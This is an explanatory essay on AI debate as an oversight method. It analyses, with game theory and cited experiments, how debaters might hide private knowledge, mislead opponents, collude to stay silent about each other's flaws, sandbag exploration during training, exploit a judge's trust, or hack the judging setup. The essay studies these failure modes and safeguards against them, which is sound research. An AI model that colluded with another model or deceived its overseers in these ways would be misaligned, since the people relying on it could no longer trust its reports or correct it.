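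In a single debate, Alice should use the judge's weakness. Bob has to guess which of the two kinds of argument she will make, so she expects 0.5. But if she does this in the first of ten debates, Bob sees her choice and knows what to prepare for in the other nine. She could instead ignore what she knows about the weakness and toss a coin in each debate to choose the kind of argument. She then expects 0.25 in every debate, whatever Bob does.

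| Alice's strategy over ten debates | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Use the knowledge from the start | 0.5 |
| Hide it throughout | 2.5 |
| Hide it for nine debates and use it in the last | 2.75 |

The best strategy for a single debate is therefore a poor one for a series, even though the totals are zero-sum and the game never changes. The judge is also worse off, because Alice has a reason not to mention a weakness that the company would want to fix.

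Aumann and Maschler found the value of such games when the series is very long and what matters is the average payoff. Let p be the probability that Bob initially gives to one of the two possible facts, and let u(p) be the value of a single round in which Alice has to ignore what she knows. In the example, u(p) = p(1 − p), which is 1/4 when p = 1/2. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) states their result that the value per round is the *concavification* of u, the lowest curve that lies nowhere below u and never bends upwards. The curve p(1 − p) already has this shape, so in a long series Alice can't average more than 1/4 and does best by hiding her knowledge. Over N rounds, tricks such as using the knowledge at the end gain her at most a constant times the square root of N in total.

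In other games, the informed player does better by revealing some of her knowledge. In another standard example, Alice has two rows and Bob has three columns. Her payoffs in the two rows are (4, 0, 2) and (4, 0, −2) if fact A is true, and (0, 4, −2) and (0, 4, 2) if fact B is true. The two facts are equally likely.

| Alice's strategy over ten rounds | Expected total she can count on |
|---|---|
| Hide what she knows, by mixing the rows evenly | 0 |
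| Reveal it, by always playing row one for A and row two for B | 2 |
| Choose the row that fits the fact with probability 3/4, otherwise the other, and keep to it | 10 |

With the last strategy, Bob sees row one and concludes that A is true with probability 3/4. This keeps him from using either the column that would beat Alice if he knew the fact or the one that would beat her if he knew nothing. To give him this belief, Alice has to spend a quarter of the time playing as if the opposite fact were true. Optimal play in a series of debates can thus require a debater to mislead the opponent to a precise degree.

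The incentive to hide or distort depends on how long the private fact stays relevant. Bressaud and Quas (2014), in *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information*, studied the game about the judge's weakness when the private fact stays the same from one round to the next with a probability between 1/2 and 1. At 1/2, each round is a fresh draw, so Alice loses nothing later by revealing the fact now. She can play every round as if it were the only one and win half the time. This is good for Alice, and it also lets the company treat the debates as separate games.

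### Removing private knowledge

Two copies of the same model with the same inputs have little private knowledge to begin with. In Kovařík and Carey's basic model, both debaters see the whole relevant world, and they treat debaters with different information as an extension. In practice there are several ways for the gap to arise:

- The acting agent may be one of the debaters and have notes on why it made an edit.
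- One debater may have opened files or run tools that the other has not.
- The debaters may be different models, with different training data.
- One of them may keep a private record of the arguments that have persuaded this judge.

Even identical copies can work out different things during a debate. Irving and colleagues observe that limited computing power makes debate somewhat like a game with hidden information.

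The company could start by giving both debaters the same files, notes and tools, and by showing both of them every verdict. In the example with the judge's weakness, Alice can win only by using the weakness, so Bob would learn what it is when he sees her first win. He could then prepare for it every time, and she would never win again. Her total over any number of debates would be at most 1, compared with 2.75 over ten debates when Bob could not see the verdicts. He would learn less from real verdicts, because a debater can win for many reasons and judges are not fully consistent.

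Irving and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy, though for single debates. Each debater would see the other's activations from earlier steps, which are the numbers the network computes internally as it produces its statements. The two debaters would in effect become one agent competing against itself. In training, each would have to treat the other's activations as fixed, so that Alice doesn't learn to shape hers to change what Bob does. They expected this access to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

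In a series of debates, the same arrangement would remove Alice's advantage. Bob would see that she knows the judge's weakness and could prepare for it from the second debate on, or from the first if he saw her activations before choosing his reply. Alice would then have no private knowledge to protect, so each debate could again be treated as a separate game. The method works only if Bob can interpret the activations, which is more plausible for two copies of one model than for two different models. It also misses anything Alice has stored in a file and not yet read back, so the company would still have to control what she can write down.

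## Deciding what debaters may remember: the risk of collusion

Records of earlier debates can help a debater refute its opponent, so the company has a reason to let the billing agent's debaters keep them. But records could also help the debaters enforce an agreement not to point out each other's flaws. This would be collusion, meaning cooperation between debaters against the judge's interests. Debaters gain nothing from collusion while their total payoffs are zero-sum, but if the rewards are even slightly non-zero-sum, memory can make it worthwhile.

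### Rewards that both debaters can share

A developer can break the zero-sum condition with a change that looks sensible. Kovařík and Carey give the examples of a bonus for both debaters when both answers seem good and a penalty for both when a debate is inconclusive. They describe the resulting incentive as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me".

In 2018, Irving and colleagues considered a similar bonus, which would reward both debaters when both are honest. Such a bonus might be meant to make training safer, since training AI systems to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. But nobody can define honesty in advance, so the debaters could earn the bonus by both telling lies that sound consistent.

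A penalty for inconclusive debates can do harm even in a single debate. In an invented example, Alice has noticed a serious flaw in an edit to the billing software, but the flaw is hard to explain and might only confuse the judge. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

| | Alice wins | Bob wins | Undecided | Alice's payoff if undecided is a draw | Alice's payoff if undecided costs both 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
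| **Alice keeps quiet** | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| **Alice raises the flaw** | 48% | 32% | 20% | 0.16 | −0.04 |

Alice raises the flaw if an undecided debate counts as a draw, but keeps quiet if it lowers her score by 1. The penalty therefore suppresses objections that are hard to explain, which are the ones a judge is least likely to find without help.

Debaters' aims may also not be exactly opposed even when their rewards are. Suppose that during training the judge always praised the winner and recorded the winner's name in a log. Alice might learn to pursue the log entry and Bob the praise. If they later found a way to edit the log, each could get what it wanted from the same debate. Different beliefs can have a similar effect. If Alice and Bob each expect an unsafe script to produce evidence for their own side, both will urge the judge to run it.

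*The “AI Debate” Debate* raises the more drastic possibility that a debater tricks the operator into running code that takes over the world and settles the debate in its favour. Irving and colleagues expected the opponent to point out attempts to manipulate the judge or hack the software, since pointing them out would win the debate. They also suggested keeping statements short, so that manipulating the judge would take many of them. Relying on the opponent is a weaker defence against a hack that lets both debaters win forever. Bob would win the current debate by reporting the hack but give up the wins it would bring him in all later ones, so he has little reason to report it if he values those debates.

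Some researchers nevertheless favour less adversarial rules. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposed scoring that is not zero-sum, partly to stop a dishonest debater from arguing forever, but its author later conceded that the post gives little argument for it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Its system directs two models to find the exact point on which they disagree and examine the evidence together. Non-expert models judged correctly 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. Models that follow such instructions may well inform a judge better than opponents do. But if developers also rewarded both models for reaching agreement, the models would have the same incentive to overlook flaws as debaters who share a bonus.

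### How memory can sustain silence

Suppose the company gives each debater a bonus of 0.2 when neither finds fault with the other, and both answers contain a flaw. Each debater can expose the other's flaw or keep silent. In each cell, Alice's payoff comes first.

| | Bob exposes | Bob keeps silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice exposes** | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **Alice keeps silent** | −1, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 |

In a single debate, Alice scores higher by exposing Bob's flaw, whatever he does, since 1 is more than 0.2 and 0 is more than −1. The same is true for Bob, so the judge hears about both flaws.

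Now suppose the debates continue without end and both debaters remember them. Each could keep silent until the other exposes a flaw, and then expose flaws in every later debate. Game theorists call this a grim trigger strategy. If both follow it, each earns

0.2 + 0.2γ + 0.2γ² + … = 0.2 / (1 − γ)

A debater who breaks the silence receives 1 immediately and 0 in every later debate. A debater who stays silent does at least as well when 0.2 / (1 − γ) ≥ 1, that is, when γ is at least 0.8.

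A smaller bonus requires more patient debaters. With a bonus b, the condition becomes γ ≥ 1 − b, so a bonus of 0.01 is enough when γ = 0.99. The arrangement fails for every γ below 1 only if there is no bonus.

This is a special case of the folk theorem, a basic result about repeated games. The theorem covers any pair of average payoffs that the players can reach together and that gives each player more than the opponent could hold them to. If γ is close enough to 1, some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game produces those payoffs. In the example, each debater can secure 0 by always exposing flaws, so 0.2 each qualifies. An unequal arrangement also qualifies if Bob always keeps silent and Alice exposes him in one debate out of eight. Alice then averages 0.3 and Bob 0.05.

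Colluding and exposing every flaw are both equilibria of the repeated game, and the theorem doesn't determine which one training will reach. In a zero-sum game, however, no pair of payoffs meets the theorem's condition that both players get more than they can guarantee themselves, because whatever one player gains above the value of the game, the other loses.

The debaters can't sustain their silence about flaws if both know which debate is last. If that is debate 200, neither can lose anything later by exposing a flaw in it, so both will. Staying silent in debate 199 then can't secure the other's silence in debate 200, so both expose flaws there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier debate.

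The company shouldn't rely on this. The billing agent stops when the work is finished, so the debaters may not know which debate is the last, and they may meet again in the next run. A 20% chance of stopping after each debate acts like γ = 0.8, so debaters can sustain silence even in a series that averages only five debates. The backward reasoning also requires each debater to be sure that the other follows it. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues showed in 1982 that a small chance of facing an opponent who always returns cooperation can lead rational players to cooperate through most of a long series.

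### Collusion between language models in repeated games

Pricing experiments test these predictions most directly. In a single period a seller gains by undercutting its rival, but over time both earn more if neither does, so their incentives resemble those of the silent debaters. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on the language model DeepSeek-R1 set prices for competing sellers. The agents saw their own prices, sales and profits but not the formula for demand. The researchers controlled each agent's patience by telling it the period over which to maximise profit.

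| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| Two patient agents of different size (32 and 14 billion parameters) | 21% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results for patience agree with the theory. Unequal data weakened collusion because, in the researchers' model, an agent cannot credibly threaten to punish a rival whose actions it cannot see. A difference in model size hardly mattered, since the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Adding competitors did not always weaken collusion, as three patient agents raised prices by 36%, more than two did.

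Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied a setting closer to oversight, in which two agents repeatedly checked each other's reports on whether a Python function had a bug. An agent was allowed to accept the other's report only after seeing the complete record of the other's work. These records were at least 2,000 characters long, but each message could contain only 200, so the agents could follow the rule only by rejecting every report. Accepting usually earned more reward. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted.

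For each of three models, the experiment used 15 pairs of agents that had already colluded twice. Cahyono saved each pair's history at that point and continued it under different conditions. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The agents learned that rewards had stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
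| A penalty for each violation, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stopped and both agents lost their past chat | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Rewards stopped and both agents lost all memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A new agent replaced one of the pair, rewards stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A new agent replaced one of the pair, rewards continued | 33% | 79% | 49% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, so the reward was necessary to start the collusion, but memory could keep it going afterwards. Once rewards had stopped, the agents that remained after a replacement still accepted between 56% and 99% of the newcomers' reports, depending on the model, though the newcomers accepted none of theirs.

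This is weaker evidence about debate than the word "collusion" suggests. Cahyono regards the initial behaviour as a reasonable adaptation to a rule that nobody could follow. The agents were accepting summaries, not hiding errors they knew about. When Cahyono let the colluding agents exchange complete records and planted faulty work, they accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The study also followed only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, so it may overstate how persistent collusion is.

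Agents may also accept a means of colluding when someone offers it. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) put four agents in a bluffing card game or a contest over a shared resource. They offered one agent a secret message channel or secret strategic hints, which it could share with a partner of its choice. Although the offer stated that the tool was unfair to the other agents, ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. When the researchers described the tools neutrally, Qwen accepted the channel in 58% of offers and Claude in 100%.

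One unwilling partner was enough to prevent most alliances. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints, but only 3% of the offers led to an alliance, because it nearly always chose Claude as its partner and Claude refused. This result is encouraging for a company that pairs different models, though Claude's response to the neutral wording suggests that such refusals are fragile.

None of these games was zero-sum or had a judge who heard arguments. Studies of debate have tended to assume that debaters won't collude. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), for example, assumes that both debaters will faithfully argue against each other. No published experiment appears to have measured whether debaters trained on a judge's verdicts learn to hold back criticism of each other over a series of debates.

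### Copies that coordinate without memory

Two copies of one model might keep silent even if neither remembers an earlier debate. Alice could reason that Bob has the same weights and faces the same choice, so he will probably do whatever she does. Let q be the probability that he makes the same choice. In the example with the bonus of 0.2, her expected payoffs are then

Silence: 0.2q − (1 − q)
Exposure: 1 − q

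Silence comes out ahead when q is above 1/1.1, or about 91%. Copies that receive nearly identical inputs could reach that level.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) found that models can coordinate without communicating. It tested more than 20 models in games where players succeed by choosing the same answer from several options. The models often matched or outperformed people, although people did clearly better on one of the two sets of questions. Models from the same family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups. Copies of one model might therefore agree easily on which flaws to leave alone, but each would still have a reason to break the agreement. In the games, a player gains by matching the choice it expects from the other, whereas a debater who expects its opponent to stay silent about flaws gains by speaking up.

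The counterargument is that Alice's choice does not cause Bob's. Whatever he does, she earns more by exposing his flaw, and self-play training rewards her for doing so. Suppose the model exposes flaws with probability p, and each copy chooses independently. Against a copy of itself, exposing a flaw earns 1 − p on average and staying silent earns 0.2 − 1.2p. Exposing earns 0.8 + 0.2p more for every value of p, so training should make the model expose flaws more often until it never stays silent.

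This works only if the model sometimes tries exposing a flaw. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out how debate could support a claim that an AI system is safe, warns of *exploration hacking*, in which debaters avoid trying a highly rewarded strategy so that training will not reinforce it. If each debater exposed a flaw with a probability of one in a million, the 200,000 debates needed for 1,000 billing runs would contain 0.4 exposures on average, so training would probably never reward the behaviour. The safety case therefore needs an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the model is not passing up substantial reward. Researchers do not yet know how to provide one.

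### Safeguards and their limits

The most important safeguard is to make the payoffs strictly opposed, which the company can do by rewarding each debater with its own score minus the other's. Mutual silence then gives each debater 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, while exposing a silent opponent gives 1 − (−1) = 2, so no discount factor makes silence worthwhile. An undecided debate should count as a draw. The debaters should also get no reward from the task itself, since two debaters who both gain when the billing software passes its tests have a reason to overlook the same flaw. The sepsis debaters met this condition.

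Rewarding each debate only by its own verdict also makes collusion harder. With γ = 0, no later payoff can make up for the 0.8 that a debater loses by keeping silent when its opponent is also silent. The finding that short-sighted sellers did not collude supports this. But neither measure changes aims that a debater has already learned, and in Cahyono's experiment the behaviour continued after the reward stopped. A company that discovers a faulty reward should therefore both correct it and clear the debaters' records.

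Without past transcripts, a debater can't tell whether its opponent kept silent before, so it can't reward silence or punish exposure. The company should remove verdicts and private notes along with the transcripts, because in Cahyono's experiment deleting one part of the memory usually failed to end the collusion. However, honest debaters then lose the benefit of the records too. The safeguard also fails if information gets through another way, such as in notes a debater leaves in the code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had shared messages and files.

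Giving each debater a new opponent every time makes it harder to punish a debater for exposing an opponent's flaw. In a small pool, though, a debater whose flaw has been exposed could start exposing everyone else's, and the retaliation could eventually reach the debater who exposed the first flaw. New debaters can also learn to collude from old ones. While rewards continued, Gemini pairs in which only one colluder had been replaced returned to collusion within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new.

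Pairing different models reduces the risk that copies will reason their way to the same choice, but it doesn't reliably prevent collusion. When Cahyono replaced one colluder with an agent running a different model and kept the rewards the same, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs. Keppo and colleagues found stronger protection when one seller was a language model and the other used Q-learning, which kept prices within 2% to 8% of the competitive level. But a debater that cannot understand its opponent's signals would probably also be bad at refuting its arguments. Debate needs opponents of similar strength, and copies are automatically well matched. Two debaters may also support the same unsafe action because each expects a different result from it. This is less likely with copies, since they share most of their beliefs.

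UK AISI's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asks what precise definition of independence between models such protocols need. The answer affects what a company should check, because two copies of one model with separate records can still make the same choice, and two different models can exchange messages through a shared folder.

The agenda also notes that AI systems may be able to make credible commitments by showing each other their code or reasoning. Sharing files, verdicts and activations to remove private knowledge could therefore help debaters collude. If Bob can see from Alice's activations that she will stay silent only if he does, both could stay silent even in a single debate, and a known last round would no longer prevent it. If their payoffs are strictly opposed, they would gain nothing by this, so the company can share information freely. If it suspects that they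 could both gain from colluding, it should withhold past transcripts and access to activations, even though this leaves some private knowledge.

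## Deciding what the judge may remember

Withholding records from the debaters doesn't settle what the judge may remember. A judge who hears 200 debates about the same billing software learns facts about the code, gets used to deciding similar questions a certain way, forms an opinion of each debater and may become better at judging.

| What the judge carries over | How it can help | How it can mislead her | What it tempts debaters to do |
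|---|---|---|---|
| Facts established earlier | She does not have to settle the same point twice | A false finding affects every later debate that relies on it | Slip in a useful claim when the opponent has little reason to contest it |
| Precedents for similar questions | Her verdicts are consistent, and debaters know what to expect | She repeats an old mistake or overlooks a difference between two cases | Win an easy case first, then present a harder one as the same |
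| Each debater's record | She can be wary of a debater who often lies | She trusts a debater who is wrong this time | Build up trust cheaply and use it when most is at stake |
| Skill at judging | She asks better questions and recognises common tricks | She relies on signs of lying that no longer hold | Imitate the signs of honesty |

The company can control this memory more closely with a model than with a person. A model that starts every debate with an empty context can't draw on facts, verdicts or debaters' records from earlier debates, but it keeps the skill it gained in training. A person can't forget on request, so to get the same effect the company would need a different judge for each debate, each of whom had already practised on other runs.

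### Facts and precedents

Suppose that at action 5, in a debate about a log file, Alice says the billing software rounds every total before printing it. The claim is false, but Bob lets it pass because it doesn't matter to that debate and he can use only a few words. At action 12, Alice uses the claim to argue that decimal fractions are harmless. A judge who had noted her earlier claim as an established fact would be inclined to agree.

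Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that a claim is more reliable if the opponent fails to refute it, even without explicit evidence. This holds only if the opponent had something to gain by refuting it. The judge's notes should therefore include the evidence for each fact and whether anyone contested it, and either debater should be free to reopen any recorded fact.

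In their experiment, people judged debates about short stories that they had not read. The researchers let each person judge only one question per story, so that no one could use what they had learned in an earlier debate. A debate revealed 3.5% of the story on average, so ten debates about the same story could have shown a judge up to 35% of it. That would have spoiled a test of judges who know less than the debaters. The company would benefit from it, because its judge would gradually learn about the billing software.

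A judge that keeps precedents can apply its reasoning from one debate to later ones. If the judge once approved storing tax rates as decimal fractions, Alice can cite that verdict in a later debate about storing amounts of money. The cases look alike, but the software adds up thousands of amounts, so small errors can accumulate. Bob would have to explain this difference, which he can do only if he knows what the judge decided and why. If the judge keeps precedents, both debaters should therefore see them.

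Precedents can also form without anyone planning them. Michael and colleagues did not tell their judges to punish lies heavily, but the judges usually decided strongly against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. The researchers suggest letting judges and debaters set such norms openly in later experiments. A judge could announce, for example, that she will penalise lies as heavily as possible. A written rule is probably safer than a habit, because it does not depend on which cases came first.

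### When a good record outweighs the evidence

A debater's record is the riskiest thing for the judge to remember. Suppose Alice and Bob defend opposite answers, and what the judge hears is four times as likely if Bob is right. Without any opinion of the debaters, she would give Alice a 20% chance of being right. But Alice's record makes the judge trust her by 9 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the two odds:

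9/1 × 1/4 = 9/4

The judge now gives Alice a 69% chance and sides with her. To win, Bob would need evidence stronger than 9 to 1.

This reasoning is sound if Alice is right nine times out of ten in debates like this one, but not if this debate is hard and she earned her record in easy ones, where the judge would have caught a lie.

A debater can earn such a record while giving up little. Suppose eight easy debates come before the decisive one, and Alice starts with the wrong answer in four of them. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. If she defends a wrong answer, she wins one time in ten, so her expected payoff is −0.8, compared with −1 if she concedes. Conceding all four times therefore lowers her expected total by 0.8. If her record then turns the decisive debate from a loss into a win, she gains 2, or 20 if that debate counts ten times as much.

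Alice doesn't need to plan any of this. Lies rarely win easy debates, so ordinary training will tend to make her honest there. In hard debates, where the judge can't tell whether she is lying, training may reward a lie. Her record will look excellent in either case. Rewarding her for each debate only by its own verdict removes the incentive to build a reputation on purpose, but it doesn't make her record a good guide to her honesty in hard debates.

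*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models the deliberate version, with one agent deciding whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. An adviser becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting that reputation. According to the summary in *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), Sobel, and later Bénabou and Laroque, showed that an adviser whose interests oppose the listener's sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

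### One adviser or two debaters

Sobel's listener depends on a single informed adviser. In a debate, Bob also knows the facts, and if Alice lies, he gains by exposing the lie in the same debate. He has a record too, which the judge should weigh against Alice's.

Suppose the judge estimates each debater's honesty by Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, a debater who was honest in h of n debates has a (h + 1)/(n + 2) chance of being honest in the next one. Alice was honest in all eight earlier debates, so her chance is 9/10. Suppose also that exactly one debater is now telling the truth, that the judge treats the two records as independent, and that the evidence again favours Bob by 4 to 1.

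| Earlier debates in which Bob was honest | Odds from both records, Alice to Bob | Odds after the evidence | Judge sides with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 4 | Bob |
| 6 of 8 | 27 to 7 | 27 to 28 | Bob, narrowly |
| 4 of 8 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 4 | Alice |

If both debaters have clean records, the judge has no reason to trust one more than the other and decides on the evidence. Competition thus gives the judge some protection that Sobel's listener lacks, as long as both debaters are honest in the easy debates.

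Letting the judge remember past debates also gives Alice a reason to damage Bob's record. Michael and colleagues found cases in which the dishonest debater convinced the judge that the honest one had lied. Honest debaters also sometimes misread the story, and at least one lied on purpose, thinking it would help. A judge who remembered such incidents would hold them against the honest debater in later debates too.

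Another difference is that in Morris's model the truth becomes public after every round, so the listener can check the advice, whereas the judge of the billing debates often has only her own verdicts to go by. If she counts a win as a sign of honesty, every lie that wins improves the liar's record. A record should therefore include only debates that someone later checked against the facts.

### Honest debaters who worry about their reputation

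Morris also shows that reputation can silence an honest adviser. In his model the adviser receives a signal about whether the true state is 0 or 1, and the signal is correct with probability γ (here not a discount factor). A good adviser wants what the listener wants. A bad one always wants the listener to lean towards 1. In the last round, when reputation no longer matters, the good adviser reports her signal and the bad one always says 1. A listener who hears 1 then gives state 1 a probability of

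(1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ)

where λ is the probability that the adviser is good. If signals are right 90% of the time, this is 63% for λ = 0.5 and 83% for λ = 0.9. Good advisers need a good reputation to be believed.

Bad advisers say 1 more often, so saying 1 in an earlier round lowers an adviser's reputation even when 1 turns out to be correct. A good adviser who sees a 1 may therefore report 0 to keep her influence in later rounds. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice carries no information.

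Critics of the billing agent could behave similarly. If some critics raise false alarms, any critic who raises an alarm looks more like one of them. A critic who notices a minor flaw might say nothing, so that the judge will believe the next, more serious warning. Bob, who is defending the edit, has no reason to mention the flaw either. The comparison is imperfect because Morris's good adviser wants the listener to decide well, whereas debaters trained on verdicts want to win, and because Morris leaves out cases with several informed parties. But a critic who cares about later wins would still have much the same reason to keep quiet.

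Morris separates three effects of letting the listener learn from past advice:

- Bad advisers give less biased advice, because they want to be believed later. Morris calls this the discipline effect.
- The listener finds out who is good and who is bad. This is the sorting effect.
- Good advisers may hold back sincere advice. This is the political correctness effect.

Any of the three can outweigh the others, depending on the numbers, so the company can't decide from theory alone whether its judge should know the debaters' records.

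### Anonymous debaters and random seats

The simplest way to keep debaters' records from affecting the verdict is to hide who is speaking. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, participants could not see who the others were until they had filled in a feedback form after the debate. The form asked them to guess who else had taken part, which was worth asking because the 19 people in the group worked together for months and might have recognized each other.

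Model judges may also recognise debaters by their style. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, noticed that judges from Google's Gemini family rated GPT-3.5 as a weaker debater than its general ability suggested. They speculate that the judges preferred text from their own family of models. Removing the debaters' names would not prevent this, but using two copies of one model would, because they share a style.

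The company should also assign the labels A and B at random before each debate, so that the judge can't link a debater's record to a label. This spreads any preference for the first or second position evenly between the debaters. Judges in the 2024 study often had such a preference, and it was stronger in debates than in the other methods. Holding every debate in both orders doubled the number of debates but didn't significantly change average accuracy, so the researchers consider random positions sufficient.

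A random draw does not hide a role from the judge, however. If she has learned that critics are right 70% of the time, she will lean towards the critic, whoever plays that role. This knowledge can be useful, but it goes out of date when the acting agent improves and has fewer real flaws to criticise.

If debaters are anonymous, a liar can't build up the judge's trust and then exploit it in a decisive debate. But the judge also loses Morris's discipline and sorting effects, so a debater who lied in one debate is trusted no less in the next. The size of this loss depends on how different the debaters are. With two copies of one model, there is nothing to sort, and hiding their identities does almost no harm. If the debaters are different models, the company could keep the records itself and use them to retrain or replace dishonest debaters, while the judge sees only the arguments. A debater's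 reputation then can't affect the verdict, but debaters still have a reason to behave well where they expect the company to check.

Anonymity also matters for the theory. If the judge's trust in the debaters changes from one debate to the next, the series becomes a stochastic game. Anonymity prevents this because she can't connect today's debaters with yesterday's.

### People who judge repeatedly

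Skill is the only item in the table that experimenters have deliberately tried to build up. Michael and colleagues recruited 12 members of New York University's debate team and seven others, who took turns as debaters and judges. In each debate, one debater defended the right answer to a question about a story and the other defended a wrong one, and both could quote the story. The judge could ask questions and stated a probability for each answer after every round. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. They also ran both methods with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants.

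| Experts | Method | Sessions | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% |

The judges saw the right answer after every debate, a leaderboard ranked them by average score, and the group met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong. The researchers provided this feedback to help judges correct their strategies quickly, but they note that it may not be available when people use debate on real questions. The company would have this problem too, since nobody can tell the judge at once whether she was right about action 12.

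The study does not report whether accuracy rose with practice. The two best judges made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them, but this could reflect talent or luck. The ten-point gap between the two methods may also partly reflect practice, because data collection began in February 2023 and the researchers added consultancy only in June, when the participants already knew debate well. The gap was still significant, though barely, when the researchers allowed for differences between individual judges, but that does not rule out an effect of practice.

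Some of the errors look like habits that training could change. In a third of the mistakes in human debates, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing her mind, so nobody had time to reply. Judges remained overconfident despite the feedback. When they were at least 95% sure in a human debate, they were right 88% of the time.

Judges can also learn the wrong lessons from practice. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write their statements, so the researchers showed the judge both statements only once both were ready. Otherwise, she could have learned to spot the liar by the delay. In the group sessions, participants advised each other to ask GPT-4 for a summary of the whole story, because it often revealed the right answer when arguing for the wrong one. Judges were more accurate when a GPT-4 consultant was lying (87%) than when it was honest (74%). A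 model trained to win debates would soon stop revealing the right answer, and a judge who still relied on the trick would do worse than a beginner.

### Models that learn to judge

A model can gain experience through training or through examples in its prompt. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an experiment with training that used questions from the same collection of stories. A debater based on Anthropic's model Claude 2 wrote an argument for each of two answers, and a judge based on the same model chose between them. The debater learned from the judge's verdicts while the judge learned from the right answers. The researchers tested the judge on 500 questions it had not seen in training.

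| Training steps | Judge who reads the arguments | Judge who sees only the question and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The judge in the right-hand column trained on the same questions but did no better on new ones, so the improvement in the middle column probably came from reading arguments more skilfully, not from remembering facts. The gain is modest, and differences in strength between the debaters still affected the judge's accuracy considerably. The debaters never saw each other's arguments, so the judge did not learn to follow an exchange of objections and replies.

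Putting examples in the judge's prompt helped less. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested four judge models on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and reading comprehension, with 128 questions from each. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy throughout. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped all but the weakest judge when only the debaters could read the source text. On the other tasks, it helped little or not at all. Giving the judge six examples instead of none did not improve accuracy significantly. On the logic problems, 11 of the 12 errors the researchers examined in the strongest judge were mistakes in its own reasoning, which six examples are unlikely to fix. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw. The researchers suspect that models get little practice in judging debates and recommend training them for it.

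In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate the story questions, with both people and models as judges. Julian Michael says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. With consultancy, judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive, but the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Researchers in a follow-up led by Samuel Arnesen therefore trained a judge whose confidence matched its accuracy better. Debate was again the only method in which stronger debaters led to significantly more accurate verdicts.

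### Newer results, and the missing comparison

Judges also bring beliefs they formed before any debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judge factual claims about it. They completed 8.8 debates each on average, and both groups were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Among mainstream judges who were wrong before and after a session, confidence rose by 20.0% with consultancy and by 9.9% with debate. An opponent therefore seems to limit how much more confident judges become in a mistaken belief, which is encouraging for a judge who carries over a false finding from an earlier debate. These comparisons do not show whether judges improved over successive debates.

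Neither these studies nor the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues, and Google DeepMind appear to have compared judges who could use earlier debates with judges who could not. The six examples in the prompt come closest to such a comparison. The case for hiding records and for keeping facts open to challenge therefore rests on theory and invented examples.

Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by showing the same series of debates to two groups of judges and giving only one group the earlier transcripts and the debaters' records. They would have to randomise the position of the right answer. According to Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, Khan and colleagues always put it first when they showed each question in only one order. A judge who remembered earlier results could then have answered every question correctly without reading the arguments.

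## Training debaters over many debates

Debaters still depend on past debates even if a company deletes every transcript, because training changes their weights in response to earlier verdicts. The billing agent's debaters have to find an optimal strategy over the 200,000 debates of 1,000 training runs, against opponents that are learning at the same time. Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play would reach an approximate equilibrium, which their claim about optimal play requires. They took encouragement from Go, but they knew of no theory that explained why self-play should converge.

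### Regret

A player's *regret* is the extra payoff that the best single strategy, chosen with hindsight and used in every round, would have earned. For Alice, after T rounds, it is

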